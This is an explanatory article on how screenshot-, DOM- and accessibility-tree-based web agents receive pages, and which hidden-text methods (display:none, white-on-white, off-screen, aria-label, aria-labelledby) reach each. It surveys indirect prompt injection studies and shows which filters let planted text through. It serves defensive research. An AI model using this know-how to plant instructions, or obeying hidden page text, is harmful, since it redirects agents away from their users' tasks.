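# Screenshot-based and DOM-based web agents: which hidden text reaches each

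## How a web page becomes an agent's input

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and clicks, types or navigates for a user. If the user asks it to compare hotels or cancel a subscription, it works through the sites page by page until it finishes. Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser extension, open to every paying customer, that reads pages, follows links and fills in forms under the user's existing logins, and no longer needs approval for each action.

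A server sends a web page as code, and the browser turns that code into the picture people see. An agent may receive the code, the picture, something in between, or several of these together. Text that no human visitor will notice can therefore still end up in a model's input, depending on how the page's author hid it and which form of the page the agent's developers chose.

### Observe, decide, act

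*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop that web agents share. The agent's software gathers content from the current page and sends it to the model along with the user's original task. The model returns an instruction, such as clicking the button labelled "Continue". The software carries it out, the page changes, and the cycle starts again. Google's *Computer use* documentation describes the same loop. Each request contains the user's prompt and a screenshot, and the reply contains a suggested action for the developer's own code to perform.

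Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write one step of an agent that works from screenshots as a formula:

*a*ₜ = π(*p*, *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the screenshot at step *t*, *p* is the prompt (the developer's instructions plus the user's request), *h*ₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, π is the model, and *a*ₜ is the action it chooses. The formula also fits other web agents if text replaces the screenshot. Words that are on the page but missing from *x*ₜ cannot influence the model at that step. Because the history includes earlier observations, words that were captured can stay in the input for later steps, and developers decide for how long. One of the two test set-ups in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) caps the input at 26,000 tokens (word fragments) and, past that, replaces the oldest turns with a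 short summary.

The agent is vulnerable because *p* and *x*ₜ arrive together. As Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), many applications join trusted instructions and outside content in a single context, and nothing in it reliably marks where one ends and the other begins. In indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this by planting instructions in content an agent will read, to redirect it from the user's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which already covered hidden text. They tested the Bing Chat sidebar that Microsoft's Edge browser had at the time, which could read the open page. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. Anthropic gives customers the example of a harmless-looking to-do list or email that contains invisible instructions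 for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements.

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-facing servers for known injection phrases, and confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. Because they searched for known wording, the true number is probably higher. Site operators had placed 78% of the instances on their own sites, many for defensive reasons. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose bots. Human visitors could not see 87% of the instances.

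### From source code to pixels

Take a shop page that sells a kettle. Its HTML source includes these three lines:

```html
<h1>Enamel kettle</h1>
<p>Price: £38</p>
<p style="display:none">QUARTZ</p>
```

QUARTZ is a harmless marker word that appears nowhere else on the page, so anyone can check whether it is still present at a given stage.

The browser first parses the source into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of the page's elements, attributes and text. The three lines become a heading and two paragraphs, each with its text beneath it in the tree, and the second paragraph has a style attribute. Kosaka explains in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* that the parser never rejects bad markup. It silently repairs missing or misplaced tags, and JavaScript on the page can then add or change elements. The DOM may therefore differ considerably from the source the server sent.

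Next the browser reads the CSS, the rules that set a page's appearance, and works out a computed style for every element, which includes properties such as colour, font size and position. Elements without their own CSS get values from the browser's default style sheet. QUARTZ is still in the tree at this stage, but its `display` value is set to `none`.

During layout, the browser walks through the DOM and the computed styles and builds another tree, the layout tree, with coordinates and box sizes for whatever will take up room on the page. QUARTZ gets no box, but an element with `visibility:hidden` does, so it leaves a gap the size of its box. CSS can also insert text before an element, and Kosaka notes that such text enters the layout tree although the DOM does not contain it. Grigorik (2014), in *Render-tree Construction, Layout, and Paint*, calls the corresponding structure the render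 tree and adds that it also omits script and meta tags.

Next, in the painting step, the browser converts the layout tree into an ordered list of drawing commands (for example, background, then text, then a rectangle). The order determines which elements cover others. Finally, the browser turns the commands into pixels and assembles them into the frame that appears on the screen.

### Where the views branch off

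A view is one form in which software can hand a page to a model. Views leave the pipeline at different stages.

Raw HTML is the earliest form of a page that the software can pass to the model. The software can send the server's reply before a browser has processed it, sometimes with the HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that precede the page. It can also let the browser build the DOM and then convert it back to HTML. Either way, the model gets the words along with what may be a lot of tags and attributes. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight takes up more than 100 lines.

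Extracted text is what remains after a program removes the HTML tags from a page. Khodayari and colleagues extracted theirs with BeautifulSoup, a library that parses HTML without rendering the page. Other extractors read the text from a running browser after it has applied the page's styles, and the two methods can produce different text from the same page.

The accessibility tree is the browser's simplified version of the DOM for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties of the tree's objects: a name, a description, a role such as "button" and a state such as "checked". The browser has its own rules for which elements to include. The weight field that filled 100 lines of HTML takes up only a few lines in the tree, which is much of why developers like the format.

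A screenshot is taken at the end of rendering, after the browser paints the page. It usually covers only the part of the page in the window, and software often shrinks it before the model receives it. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Agent Are You?* that an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button below the visible part, while an agent that works from the DOM or the accessibility tree may already have that button in its input.

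*TimeWarp* (2026), an evaluation of web agents on old versions of websites, shows an early Wikipedia home page in three of these forms. In the HTML, the page's title is a heading element wrapped around a link. In the accessibility tree, it is two lines, a heading and a link, both named "HomePage". In the screenshot, it is a dark shape on a light background that the model has to recognise as letters. The evaluation's software has also added ID numbers and visibility marks to the HTML. Developers usually alter a view before passing it to the model. The text-based set-up in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* cuts the accessibility tree down to elements that are visible and clickable. Saying that an agent reads the accessibility tree is therefore incomplete without a description of how the tree was filtered.

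Different views of the same page can also contradict each other. Kang and colleagues built a quiz in which the answer buttons' HTML IDs do not match their visible text, to test which of the two an agent relies on.

### Three agent designs

A screenshot-based agent sees a page only as an image. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) specify that such an agent gets no page text or list of elements and has to give the screen coordinates of each click. Kang and colleagues say that OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google work mainly from screenshots.

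A DOM-based agent reads text or element lists taken from the DOM or the accessibility tree. For example, the open-source agent Browser Use parses the page's HTML, while WebSurfer, the browsing component of the AutoGen framework, relies on the accessibility tree. Kang and colleagues put these two in separate classes, but both get their text from the page's structure rather than its appearance.

A hybrid agent receives a screenshot and structural text together. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the text is a numbered list of the page's interactive elements with their roles and labels, and the agent picks its target by number. Developers combine views because each has gaps. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to site owners, Kulikowski and More describe a plain `<div>` element that CSS and JavaScript have turned into a button. The HTML tag doesn't identify it as a button,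 and a screenshot shows where it is but not what it will do. According to *Building Browser Agents*, an agent without reliable information about which elements cover others may also try to click on things behind an open dialog box.

A product's name is a poor guide to how its agent reads pages. Kang and colleagues sort mixed agents by their main way of reading pages, so their labels can leave out a secondary input. OpenAI offers developers one toolset built on screenshots and mouse actions and another that reads page text and operates controls, so two agents that run on the same model can receive quite different inputs. The input can also change from step to step. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports that Anthropic's extension has separate tools for the accessibility tree, the raw page text and a screenshot, so the input depends on which tool the model calls.

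### Reach and compliance

Hidden text reaches an agent if it is present and readable in what the model receives. The agent complies if it also acts on that text. In the notation of Du and colleagues, reach concerns *x*ₜ and compliance concerns *a*ₜ.

When an agent receives a page as text, anyone with access to that input can check whether it contains the hidden text by searching it, without running the model. Screenshots are harder to check because text can be in the image but too small or faint for the model to read. Measuring whether the agent follows the hidden text requires experiments, and the results can vary with the model, the task and the text's wording.

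*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a home test of whether hidden instructions reach a model and, separately, whether the model follows them. In September 2026 Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, planted six instructions in it and asked an AI system about the bins by three different routes. The text-extraction software dropped two of the instructions before they reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text. In all three runs, the system answered the question, listed the four instructions as untrusted and did not act on them. Saxton afterwards found no new files, tasks, emails or agents. A test of one page on one person's system cannot show how often models comply in general, and Saxton does not assume the same result for a page with different wording.

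Many experiments report only an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the planted text asks. A low rate may mean that the model ignored the text or that the text never reached it. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 real injections, presenting each page in four forms. They checked by hand whether the model had followed the instruction and, separately, whether it had pointed it out. Some of the injections that failed on plain text may still never have reached the model, because about half of the injections in their full collection are in HTTP headers, which text extracted from a page's HTML cannot include.

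### The example page

The kettle page can test whether text reaches an agent separately from whether the agent follows it, because none of its eleven marker words is an instruction. The words are on a white background, and the page has one visible price, £38, which any working view should contain.

Most of the placements have counterparts on real pages. Among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found hidden in displayable HTML, the most common method was text in a colour close to its background (2,397 cases), followed by text under another element (1,860), text outside the visible window (1,802) and tiny type (1,358). `display:none` and `visibility:hidden` together accounted for only 281, and zero opacity for 20. Their colour category includes any contrast ratio below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for body text, though many people can read text somewhat below that. Injections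 also combine methods, with the counts adding up to 8,726 for 2,703 hidden instances, or about three methods each. On the kettle page, every word has a single placement, so the reason it appears in a view or is missing from it is clear.

| Marker word | Placement | What the browser does | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUARTZ | `display:none` | Gives it no box | Nothing |
| WALRUS | `visibility:hidden` | Reserves its space but draws no text | A blank gap |
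| LANTERN | `opacity:0` | Lays it out, fully transparent | A blank gap |
| TURNIP | Positioned far off-screen | Gives it coordinates outside the window, beyond scrolling | Nothing |
| MAGPIE | Exactly the background colour | Draws white on white | A blank gap |
| THISTLE | Faintly different from the background | Draws off-white on white | Usually nothing; a trace if they look closely |
| PEBBLE | One-pixel type | Draws it about a pixel high | A speck at most |
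| SPARROW | Small type, capitals about 6 pixels high | Draws it normally | Fine print, legible with some effort |
| ORCHID | Under a sale banner | Paints the banner over it | The banner |
| VIOLIN | In the `aria-label` of a button, an attribute that names a control for assistive software | Keeps it as an attribute and draws the button's own text | "Add to basket" |
| CACTUS | Drawn inside the product photo | Draws the photo | The word, on the photo |

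An ordinary visitor sees a kettle with CACTUS written across it, a price, a banner, a button and a line of fine print that contains SPARROW. The visitor doesn't notice the other nine words. CACTUS is included because it exists only as pixels. The HTML has the photo's file name and a short description, but neither includes the word. SPARROW is included because its print is barely large enough to read on a full-sized screen and may become unreadable when software shrinks the image.

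## What an agent reading HTML or extracted text receives

Agents that work from a page's text usually get it as HTML, as plain text or Markdown extracted from the HTML, or as a numbered list of elements from a live browser. Ten of the kettle page's eleven marker words are in its HTML. The eleventh, CACTUS, exists only in the photo's pixels, so none of these forms can include it. How many of the ten reach the model depends mainly on whether the software that prepares the input accounts for the page's CSS.

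### Raw and trimmed HTML

If the software passes on the HTML unchanged, the model receives all ten words. Rules such as `display:none` hide text only when a browser renders the page, and the model gets the source instead. VIOLIN is included because attributes are part of the source. The source also contains comments, which are notes that developers write between `<!--` and `-->` and that browsers never display.

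The HTML of a whole page is often too long to send to a model, so developers trim it first. A raw DOM can use up a model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) in a single step, according to *How does a browser agent perceive a page vision vs dom*, a glossary entry from Notte, a company that sells browser agents. Chhabria's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web-Browsing Agents*, an article for the security-testing company Promptfoo, reports that most agent software removes only the `<script>` and `<style>` tags. Text in a `display:none` element therefore remains in the trimmed HTML. Chhabria says text hidden this way worked against nearly every agent pipeline the company had tested, but gives no figures.

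Trimming can also remove the only sign that text is hidden. QUARTZ has `display:none` on its own paragraph, so a model that receives the HTML could notice it. Many sites instead give the paragraph a class name and put the rule in a style sheet. Once the software discards the style sheet, the paragraph looks like any other. ORCHID is harder to spot even in complete HTML, since its own markup may look normal. It is hidden because the browser draws a banner over it, and a model would have to work out the page layout to know that.

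An agent can also miss text because a page is too long, whether it receives HTML or extracted text. In *WIPI*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted instructions in a copy of a real blog page and had ChatGPT open it with Web Pilot, an add-on that fetched web pages. They tested the instructions at the top, middle and end of the page, 25 times each. ChatGPT could read them back in a reported 88% of tries when they were at the top and in none when they were further down, because Web Pilot had cut the page short. An agent can therefore receive hidden text near the start of the source but miss visible text near the end.

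### Plain text and Markdown

A simple text extractor that ignores CSS treats QUARTZ exactly as it treats the price. Leaving out the ordinary words around some of the markers, its output for the kettle page would look something like this:

```text
Enamel kettle
Price: £38
QUARTZ
WALRUS
LANTERN
TURNIP
MAGPIE
THISTLE
PEBBLE
SPARROW
ORCHID
Sale
Add to basket
```

Nine marker words remain. VIOLIN is lost because it was in an attribute, and any comments are lost too. Markdown output is similar, but Markdown has notation for links and images, so a converter may keep an image's alt text, the description that browsers show if the image fails to load. Markdown has no notation for an `aria-label`, so VIOLIN is normally lost here too.

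The same pattern appeared on the open web in a bin-collection page that Saxton wrote about in October 2026. Its six instructions were in an HTML comment, a `display:none` block, white text on a white background, an image's alt text, a one-pixel element and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The extractor dropped the comment and the alt text but kept the rest, so three of the five hidden instructions got through. It kept the one-pixel element even though that element was also marked as hidden from screen readers.

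One of the six instructions asked the model to report that the bin subscription was free, though the page gave its price as £52. Saxton tried three routes, which were a phone, a run set up like a scheduled job, and a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct price. This was a small trial by a single author, but the finding about extraction is fairly dependable because it follows from how extractors work and because hidden text got through every extractor in Saxton's earlier tests.

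The result changes if the extraction happens inside a browser. Scripts can read an element's text through the standard property `innerText`, which leaves out anything under `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`. This removes QUARTZ and WALRUS but keeps the other seven words in the list above, since `innerText` ignores transparency, colour, type size, position and anything drawn on top. Another property, `textContent`, ignores styles altogether and returns all nine. Both are common ways to get a page's text, and a developer choosing between them may not be thinking about hidden text.

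### Element lists from a live browser

To build a numbered list, the agent's software goes through the page in a live browser, picks out the links, buttons and form fields, and adds some of the page's other text. The kettle page's button might appear in such a list as:

```text
[7] <button aria-label="VIOLIN"> Add to basket
```

By this point the browser has worked out every element's style and position, so the software can leave out whatever isn't visible. But programmers disagree about what counts as visible. Puppeteer is a popular library for controlling a browser with code. Its *ElementHandle.isVisible() method* page defines an element as visible if it has computed styles, its box isn't empty and its `visibility` is neither `hidden` nor `collapse`. That definition excludes QUARTZ and WALRUS. It includes LANTERN, which is fully transparent, and TURNIP, whose box isn't empty but is far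 off the screen.

There are practical reasons for such a loose definition. Testim, which makes website-testing software, gives the example of checkboxes in Angular Material, a set of ready-made page components. Each checkbox is a drawn box with a fully transparent input on top. People see the drawing and click the invisible input. If an agent's software discarded every transparent element, it could lose the checkbox along with the hidden text.

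Browser Use applies more checks, and its developers have changed them over time. Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, hosts copies of the code from several stages of the project. The oldest is a script that runs inside the page, in a version that the makers of a testing tool called QA-MCP adapted for their own use. For each piece of text, the script checks that:

1. some part of it has a box with a width and height above zero;
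2. some part with a non-empty box is within the browser window, plus a margin that the developer can set;
3. the element around it passes the browser's own `checkVisibility()` function.

Web Platform DX's *checkVisibility()* explains that the function checks for `display:none` and, optionally, for other kinds of hiding. The Browser Use script turns on the options for `visibility` and opacity. QUARTZ, WALRUS, LANTERN and TURNIP each fail one of these three checks.

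The script tests separately for covered elements by having the browser look up which element is on top at the centre of an element's box. For ORCHID's paragraph the browser returns the banner, so the paragraph fails. Checking a single point is a rough measure, because an element can be almost entirely covered and still pass if its centre is clear. The test also applies to elements rather than to the text inside them. ORCHID passes the three text checks, and whether it reaches the model depends on whether the software that writes out the list also uses the centre-point result.

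In the newest copy on Glama, Browser Use has replaced the script with a snapshot of the whole page, requested from the browser. Browser Use drops an element if its `display` is `none`, its `visibility` is `hidden`, its opacity is zero or it has no box. It also drops anything more than 1,000 pixels above or below the window, or beyond its sides. Another filter, on by default, uses the order in which the browser paints elements. This filter should remove ORCHID, because the browser paints the banner later in the same place.

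| Marker word | Puppeteer's `isVisible()` | Browser Use, older script | Browser Use, newer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUARTZ (`display:none`) | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| WALRUS (`visibility:hidden`) | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| LANTERN (`opacity:0`) | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| TURNIP (far off-screen) | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| MAGPIE | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| THISTLE (nearly background colour) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
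| PEBBLE (one-pixel type) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| SPARROW (small type) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| ORCHID (under a banner) | Kept | Passes the text checks, fails the centre-point test | Probably dropped by the paint-order filter |

The clearest gap in these checks is that none compares the colour of the text with the colour behind it. The newer Browser Use code also switches off two snapshot options that would supply background colours and text opacity. Among the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found hidden in page HTML, colour was the most common method, and `display:none`, which the checks do catch, was rare. The checks also miss tiny text, because even a one-pixel letter has a box.

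The older script is stricter than the newer code in at least one respect. Suppose the page's author made a whole box transparent and put LANTERN in a paragraph inside it. A person wouldn't see the word, because opacity applies to an element's contents as well as to the element, as the accessibility company Vispero explains. But the paragraph's own opacity value would still be 1. The function in the older script takes the surrounding elements into account, while the newer code reads only each element's own value and would let LANTERN through.

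The position check has a similar weakness. A person can't scroll up to text 600 pixels above the top of a page, but that text falls within the newer code's 1,000-pixel margin. Glama also has a copy of an intermediate version with no margin, which would drop the text. The margin presumably lets an agent receive content just below the window without scrolling. TURNIP is too far away for any of the versions to include.

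Other projects that reuse Browser Use's code can alter it further. In QA-MCP's copy, the function that checks whether an element is within the window now immediately returns "true", so every element passes. The check on text still works. Finding out what a particular agent receives therefore requires looking at the version of the code it runs.

VIOLIN isn't in the table because it reaches the model through the button's attributes, while the checks apply to the button itself, which is visible. Once the software includes the button, it adds some of the button's attributes. In the copy of the code on Glama, the defaults include `aria-label`, `title`, `alt`, `placeholder` and `value`. VIOLIN can therefore appear in an element list even if a text extractor drops it. The software also uses names from the accessibility tree. CACTUS may reach the model in an image, because Browser Use pairs the element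 list with a screenshot in the same step, as another file on Glama shows.

### The WIPI study and what has changed since

The best-known comparison of hiding methods for text-based agents dates from February 2024, when web agents were often chatbots with an add-on for fetching pages. Besides testing where text sits on a page, Wu and colleagues tried planted instructions on seven ChatGPT plugins, eight customised versions of ChatGPT and three open models. They reasoned that people see the displayed page while these tools take their text from the source, so text hidden only in the display should still reach the tools.

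To check this, they hid the same ten instructions in four ways on copies of four real pages (a news site, a forum, a blog and a search engine) and had ChatGPT open the pages with Web Pilot. They tried each combination five times, for a total of 200 tries per method. A try succeeded if ChatGPT carried out the instruction.

| Hiding method | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Font size | A millionth of a pixel | 93% |
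| Font colour | Same as the background | 96% |
| Opacity | Zero | 97% |
| Position | 100 million pixels above the page | 94.5% |

With success rates this high, text hidden by any of the four methods must have reached the model nearly every time. The ranking of the four methods means very little. The 93% for font size is identical, instruction by instruction, to the result of another experiment in the paper, in which the user also asked for a summary of the page. When the user gave only the page's address, tiny text succeeded in 97% of tries. The wording of the planted text mattered far more than how Wu and colleagues hid it. The instructions succeeded in only 35.5% of tries without the persuasive text the team had written around them.

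OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT plugins, and many agents now work in a live browser, where the four methods of hiding text no longer have the same effect. The newer Browser Use code drops text with zero opacity and text 100 million pixels away, but keeps text in the background colour. A browser probably rounds the box around text a millionth of a pixel high down to zero size, which would make it fail the older script's size check. The newer visibility check requires only that a box exists, so an empty one can pass.

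Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, found that every AI browser and extension in the test blocked simple planted instructions. But when a second model rewrote the attacks in response to each failure, even the best tools failed in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round. Cohen considers features that summarise pages or answer questions about them especially risky, partly because they take in everything on the page, including hidden elements, comments and metadata.

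Much of the software that prepares text for models still works as Web Pilot did in 2024, as Saxton's four surviving instructions show. A product with several tools for reading a page, like Anthropic's browser extension, can include both this kind of software and stricter software. If an agent uses a filtered list to find a button and then an extractor that ignores CSS to read a long article, it can miss QUARTZ at the first step and receive it at the second.

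## What an agent reading the accessibility tree receives

Browsers build the accessibility tree for people who can't see the page, so it can include text that isn't visible. An agent that reads the tree doesn't receive QUARTZ or WALRUS, although simple text extractors keep both. But it does receive several words that Browser Use's stricter filters drop, and it can receive text from attributes that extractors normally discard.

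The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the rules. Its *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026) defines the roles, states and properties, such as `aria-label`, that authors can add to HTML. *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.1* (2017), or Core-AAM, explains how a browser turns a page into an accessibility tree. *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026) explains how the browser works out each element's name. The two 2026 documents are drafts and could still change. The finished version of WAI-ARIA is 1.2, which W3C adopted in June 2023.

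### How the browser builds the tree

Core-AAM gives the gist of the procedure in five steps:

1. Include the elements that HTML's own rules call for.
2. Include elements that have ARIA roles or other ARIA attributes.
3. Exclude hidden elements and everything inside them.
4. Exclude elements that exist only for presentation, but usually keep their text.
5. Include, or add back, anything the user can focus on or interact with.

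The fifth step can override the fourth. If an author marks an element as presentational but lets keyboard users tab to it, the browser puts it back in the tree. It doesn't put back elements hidden with `display:none`, because they aren't on the screen to receive focus.

Whether hidden text reaches the agent depends mostly on the third step, where "hidden" covers only `display:none`, `visibility:hidden`, HTML's `hidden` attribute and `aria-hidden="true"`. The naming specification adds two rarer CSS settings, `visibility:collapse` and `content-visibility:hidden`. Under that specification, text with zero opacity isn't hidden, since people can still select and copy it, and neither is text off the screen or behind another object. The rules don't cover colour or type size, so white text on a white background and one-pixel text stay in the tree.

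Unlike the other attributes, `aria-hidden` removes text from the tree without changing what appears on the screen, so it can keep visible text from an agent. *Building Browser Agents* shows a form field for a weight whose HTML includes the prompt "Your answer" in an element marked `aria-hidden`, so the prompt is missing from the tree.

The marking can also remove invisible text. A browser following W3C's rules would leave the one-pixel element on Saxton's bin-collection page out of the accessibility tree, although the text extractor kept it.

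### How an element gets its name

Most of the words in the tree are either ordinary text or the names of elements. A name is a plain string with no markup, such as "Search" for a search button. Leaving aside a special rule for form controls inside labels, the browser tries these sources in order and stops at the first one that gives it any text:

1. `aria-labelledby`, which points to other elements on the page and borrows their text;
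2. `aria-label`, which contains the name itself;
3. HTML's own labels, such as an image's `alt` text or a form field's `<label>`;
4. the element's contents, including any text that CSS inserts before or after them;
5. a tooltip, such as the `title` attribute.

An element's role affects where the browser can get its accessible name. A button can take its name from its contents, while some other roles need the page author to supply one. A few roles, including paragraph, can't have a name, so an `aria-label` on a paragraph should do nothing, although the paragraph's text still enters the tree.

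The button on the kettle page has "VIOLIN" as its `aria-label`, which takes precedence over the button's contents in determining its name. The button's name is therefore "VIOLIN", while a sighted shopper sees "Add to basket". If the agent's software prints only roles and names, the model never receives the visible words. Some software also prints an element's contents, so the model receives both.

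Most uses of `aria-label` are helpful. A button that shows only a cross, for example, needs a name such as "Close" so that screen-reader users know what it does. But browsers don't compare the label with the visible text, and W3C notes that they do little checking of ARIA properties in general. A page's author can therefore put any words in the label, and the EIA attack on hybrid agents placed its instructions there.

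A desktop browser shows an element's `title` attribute only when the mouse rests on the element. The accessibility tree in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes an element whose name comes from this attribute. An agent can read such a name immediately, but a person may never hover over the element and see it.

An element can also have a description, which is a longer explanation than its name. The browser takes it from `aria-describedby`, `aria-description` or the tooltip, if the tooltip hasn't already been used for the name. Whether descriptions reach the model depends on the software. The snapshots in *Building Browser Agents* include each element's role, label, description and focus state, but other formats include only roles and names.

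### The marker words in the tree

Eight of the eleven marker words are in the kettle page's accessibility tree:

| Marker word | In the tree? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| QUARTZ (`display:none`) | No | Counts as hidden |
| WALRUS (`visibility:hidden`) | No | Counts as hidden |
| LANTERN (`opacity:0`) | Yes | Transparent text doesn't count as hidden |
| TURNIP (far off-screen) | Yes | Off-screen text doesn't count as hidden |
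| MAGPIE | Yes | No rule about colour |
| THISTLE (nearly background colour) | Yes | No rule about colour |
| PEBBLE (one-pixel type) | Yes | No rule about type size |
| SPARROW (small type) | Yes | No rule about type size |
| ORCHID (under a banner) | Yes | Covered text doesn't count as hidden |
| VIOLIN (`aria-label`) | Yes | Becomes the button's name |
| CACTUS (in the photo) | No | Exists only as pixels |

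The main difference from the newer Browser Use code is that the accessibility tree includes LANTERN, TURNIP and ORCHID. Browser Use drops the first two and probably the third. Its filters are meant to approximate what a person can see. W3C's rules have a different purpose, and they require browsers to include LANTERN in the tree.

On real pages, the exclusion rules probably remove less hidden text than the table suggests, because the four hiding methods that Khodayari and colleagues found most often all leave text in the tree. However, `display:none` removes the text even when an injection combines it with other methods.

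These results are for the tree as the browser builds it, before an agent's developers filter it.

### Hidden text that returns as a name

QUARTZ is missing from the tree because its paragraph has `display:none`. A small change to the page brings it back:

```html
<p id="note" style="display:none">QUARTZ</p>
<button aria-labelledby="note">Add to basket</button>
```

The browser still leaves the hidden paragraph out of the tree, but the button's name is now "QUARTZ" because `aria-labelledby` comes first in the naming order and points to the paragraph. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* has a similar case in which a `display:none` heading names a visible one. The hidden heading's text replaces the visible heading's own words in its name, just as "QUARTZ" replaces "Add to basket" here.

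The naming procedure explicitly allows hidden text to name an element. When working out a name, the browser normally returns an empty string for a hidden element, but if `aria-labelledby` or `aria-describedby` points directly to that element, it collects all the text inside. A hidden HTML `<label>` can name its form field in the same way. The exception lets authors give a control a fuller name than they want to display.

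Browsers used to differ in how much hidden text they included in an element's accessible name. Igalia's *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023) describes a test with four letters inside a hidden element: *a* was marked `aria-hidden`, *b* had its own `visibility:hidden`, *c* was in an ordinary tag and *d* was plain text. Firefox produced the name "abcd", Chrome "bcd" and WebKit, the engine behind Safari, only "d".

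The people working on the specification first considered using `innerText`, which some text extractors rely on. This would have been simple to explain, but `innerText` returns nothing for an element with `visibility:hidden`, and existing pages depended on names taken from such elements. Another proposal was to include only the parts of the hidden element that the page author had not hidden separately. Browsers would have struggled to do this because they discard the necessary information early in style processing.

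They eventually chose to include everything, even parts marked `aria-hidden`, as Firefox already did. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, changed its code to match. Wilcock (2024) reported the remaining difference in WebKit in *textUnderElement for hidden elements targeted by aria-labelledby should expose all subtree text*, and the bug is now marked as fixed. All three engines should therefore now give "abcd", but older test results may depend on which browser the researchers used.

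`display:none` reliably keeps text out of the accessibility tree only if no other element refers to that text. If a visible button takes its name from the hidden text, filtering the finished tree doesn't help much, because the text now belongs to the button. A developer would have to trace the name back to the element it came from.

With `aria-describedby`, QUARTZ would become the button's description instead of its name and reach only agents whose software includes descriptions. Ordinary forms use both attributes. For example, the weight field in *Building Browser Agents* takes its name from two other elements and its description from two more.

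### Text written for screen-reader users

Many legitimate sites include text meant only for screen-reader users. They usually hide it from view with a style known as "visually hidden" or "screen reader only", because `display:none` would also remove it from the accessibility tree. web.dev's *Hiding and updating content*, a guide for site developers, gives a version that shrinks the element to a one-pixel square, cuts off whatever doesn't fit and moves the element 10,000 pixels to the left.

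TURNIP is hidden in essentially the same way. The browser has no rule for distinguishing a helpful label from a planted instruction, so it includes both in the accessibility tree. A filter that removed all off-screen text would also remove the labels, and a defence that treats such text as suspicious will raise false alarms on accessible sites.

An agent reading the accessibility tree may start with text that most visitors never notice, such as the links that let keyboard users jump past a site's menus. Sites often hide these links until someone reaches them with the Tab key. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) prints the tree that an agent received from a forum page. The tree lists two such links, "Jump to main content" and "Jump to sidebar", before the forum's name or any of its posts.

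This tree also includes the full address of each link. People normally see an address only if they hover over the link or open it, so words in an address can reach the model without people seeing them.

### Neither the DOM nor the screen

Core-AAM describes the accessibility tree as roughly a subset of the DOM. Browsers leave out elements that have no meaning for the user, such as containers used only for layout. But the tree includes material that isn't in the DOM, such as parts of the browser's own interface and text that CSS adds to an element's name.

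The order of elements in the tree can also differ from the HTML, because the `aria-owns` attribute lets an author attach an element to a different parent. In one of W3C's examples, an item sits inside the first of two lists in the HTML, but the second list's `aria-owns` attribute refers to it, so the browser puts it in the second list in the tree. An agent reading the tree could associate an item with the wrong part of the page if the author misused the attribute, whether carelessly or on purpose.

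The accessibility tree contains some words that don't appear on the screen (LANTERN, VIOLIN and others) and lacks some that do. It omits text marked `aria-hidden` and words that exist only in a picture. It also omits words in charts and maps that a script draws directly as pixels, unless the page's author supplies a text version.

Some forms of the tree keep information about where a name came from. According to Core-AAM, Apple's accessibility interface uses one property for a name that is displayed and another for a name that isn't. The tree in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* comes from AT-SPI, the accessibility service on Linux desktops, and includes a field that can show that a name came from a tooltip. It also gives screen coordinates, but only for elements that have been laid out. In the paper's example, a nested reply and a page footer have no coordinates.

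An agent could treat a name with more caution if the tree indicated that people can't see it, but many tree formats for language models leave this information out to save space. The forum tree, for instance, gives each element only as a role followed by a name in quotation marks, which doesn't show whether a person can see that name.

### Tools that read the tree

Playwright MCP lets an AI assistant control a browser through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. According to its documentation, it "operates on the accessibility tree, not pixels", and works with Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and VS Code, among others. Its getting-started guide also lists Codex, Copilot CLI, Goose and several more.

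Playwright's *Snapshots* explains that every tool that interacts with the page returns a new copy of the tree. One line from a to-do list looks like this:

```text
- textbox "What needs to be done?" [ref=e5]
```

The model types in the box by giving the reference `e5`, so it needs no screenshot or coordinates. According to Playwright, sending the snapshot uses far fewer resources than sending a screenshot or the whole DOM. Readers can check which marker words a particular version includes by opening the kettle page and searching the snapshot.

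Screenshots are optional, and Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends them for maps, charts, image editors and custom controls that lack ARIA information. *Building Browser Agents* points out that many commercial sites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines, so such controls may be common. When a developer turns on vision mode, the assistant can receive both the tree and a screenshot, so CACTUS may reach it.

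Anthropic's browser extension and AutoGen's WebSurfer, both described earlier, can also read the tree.

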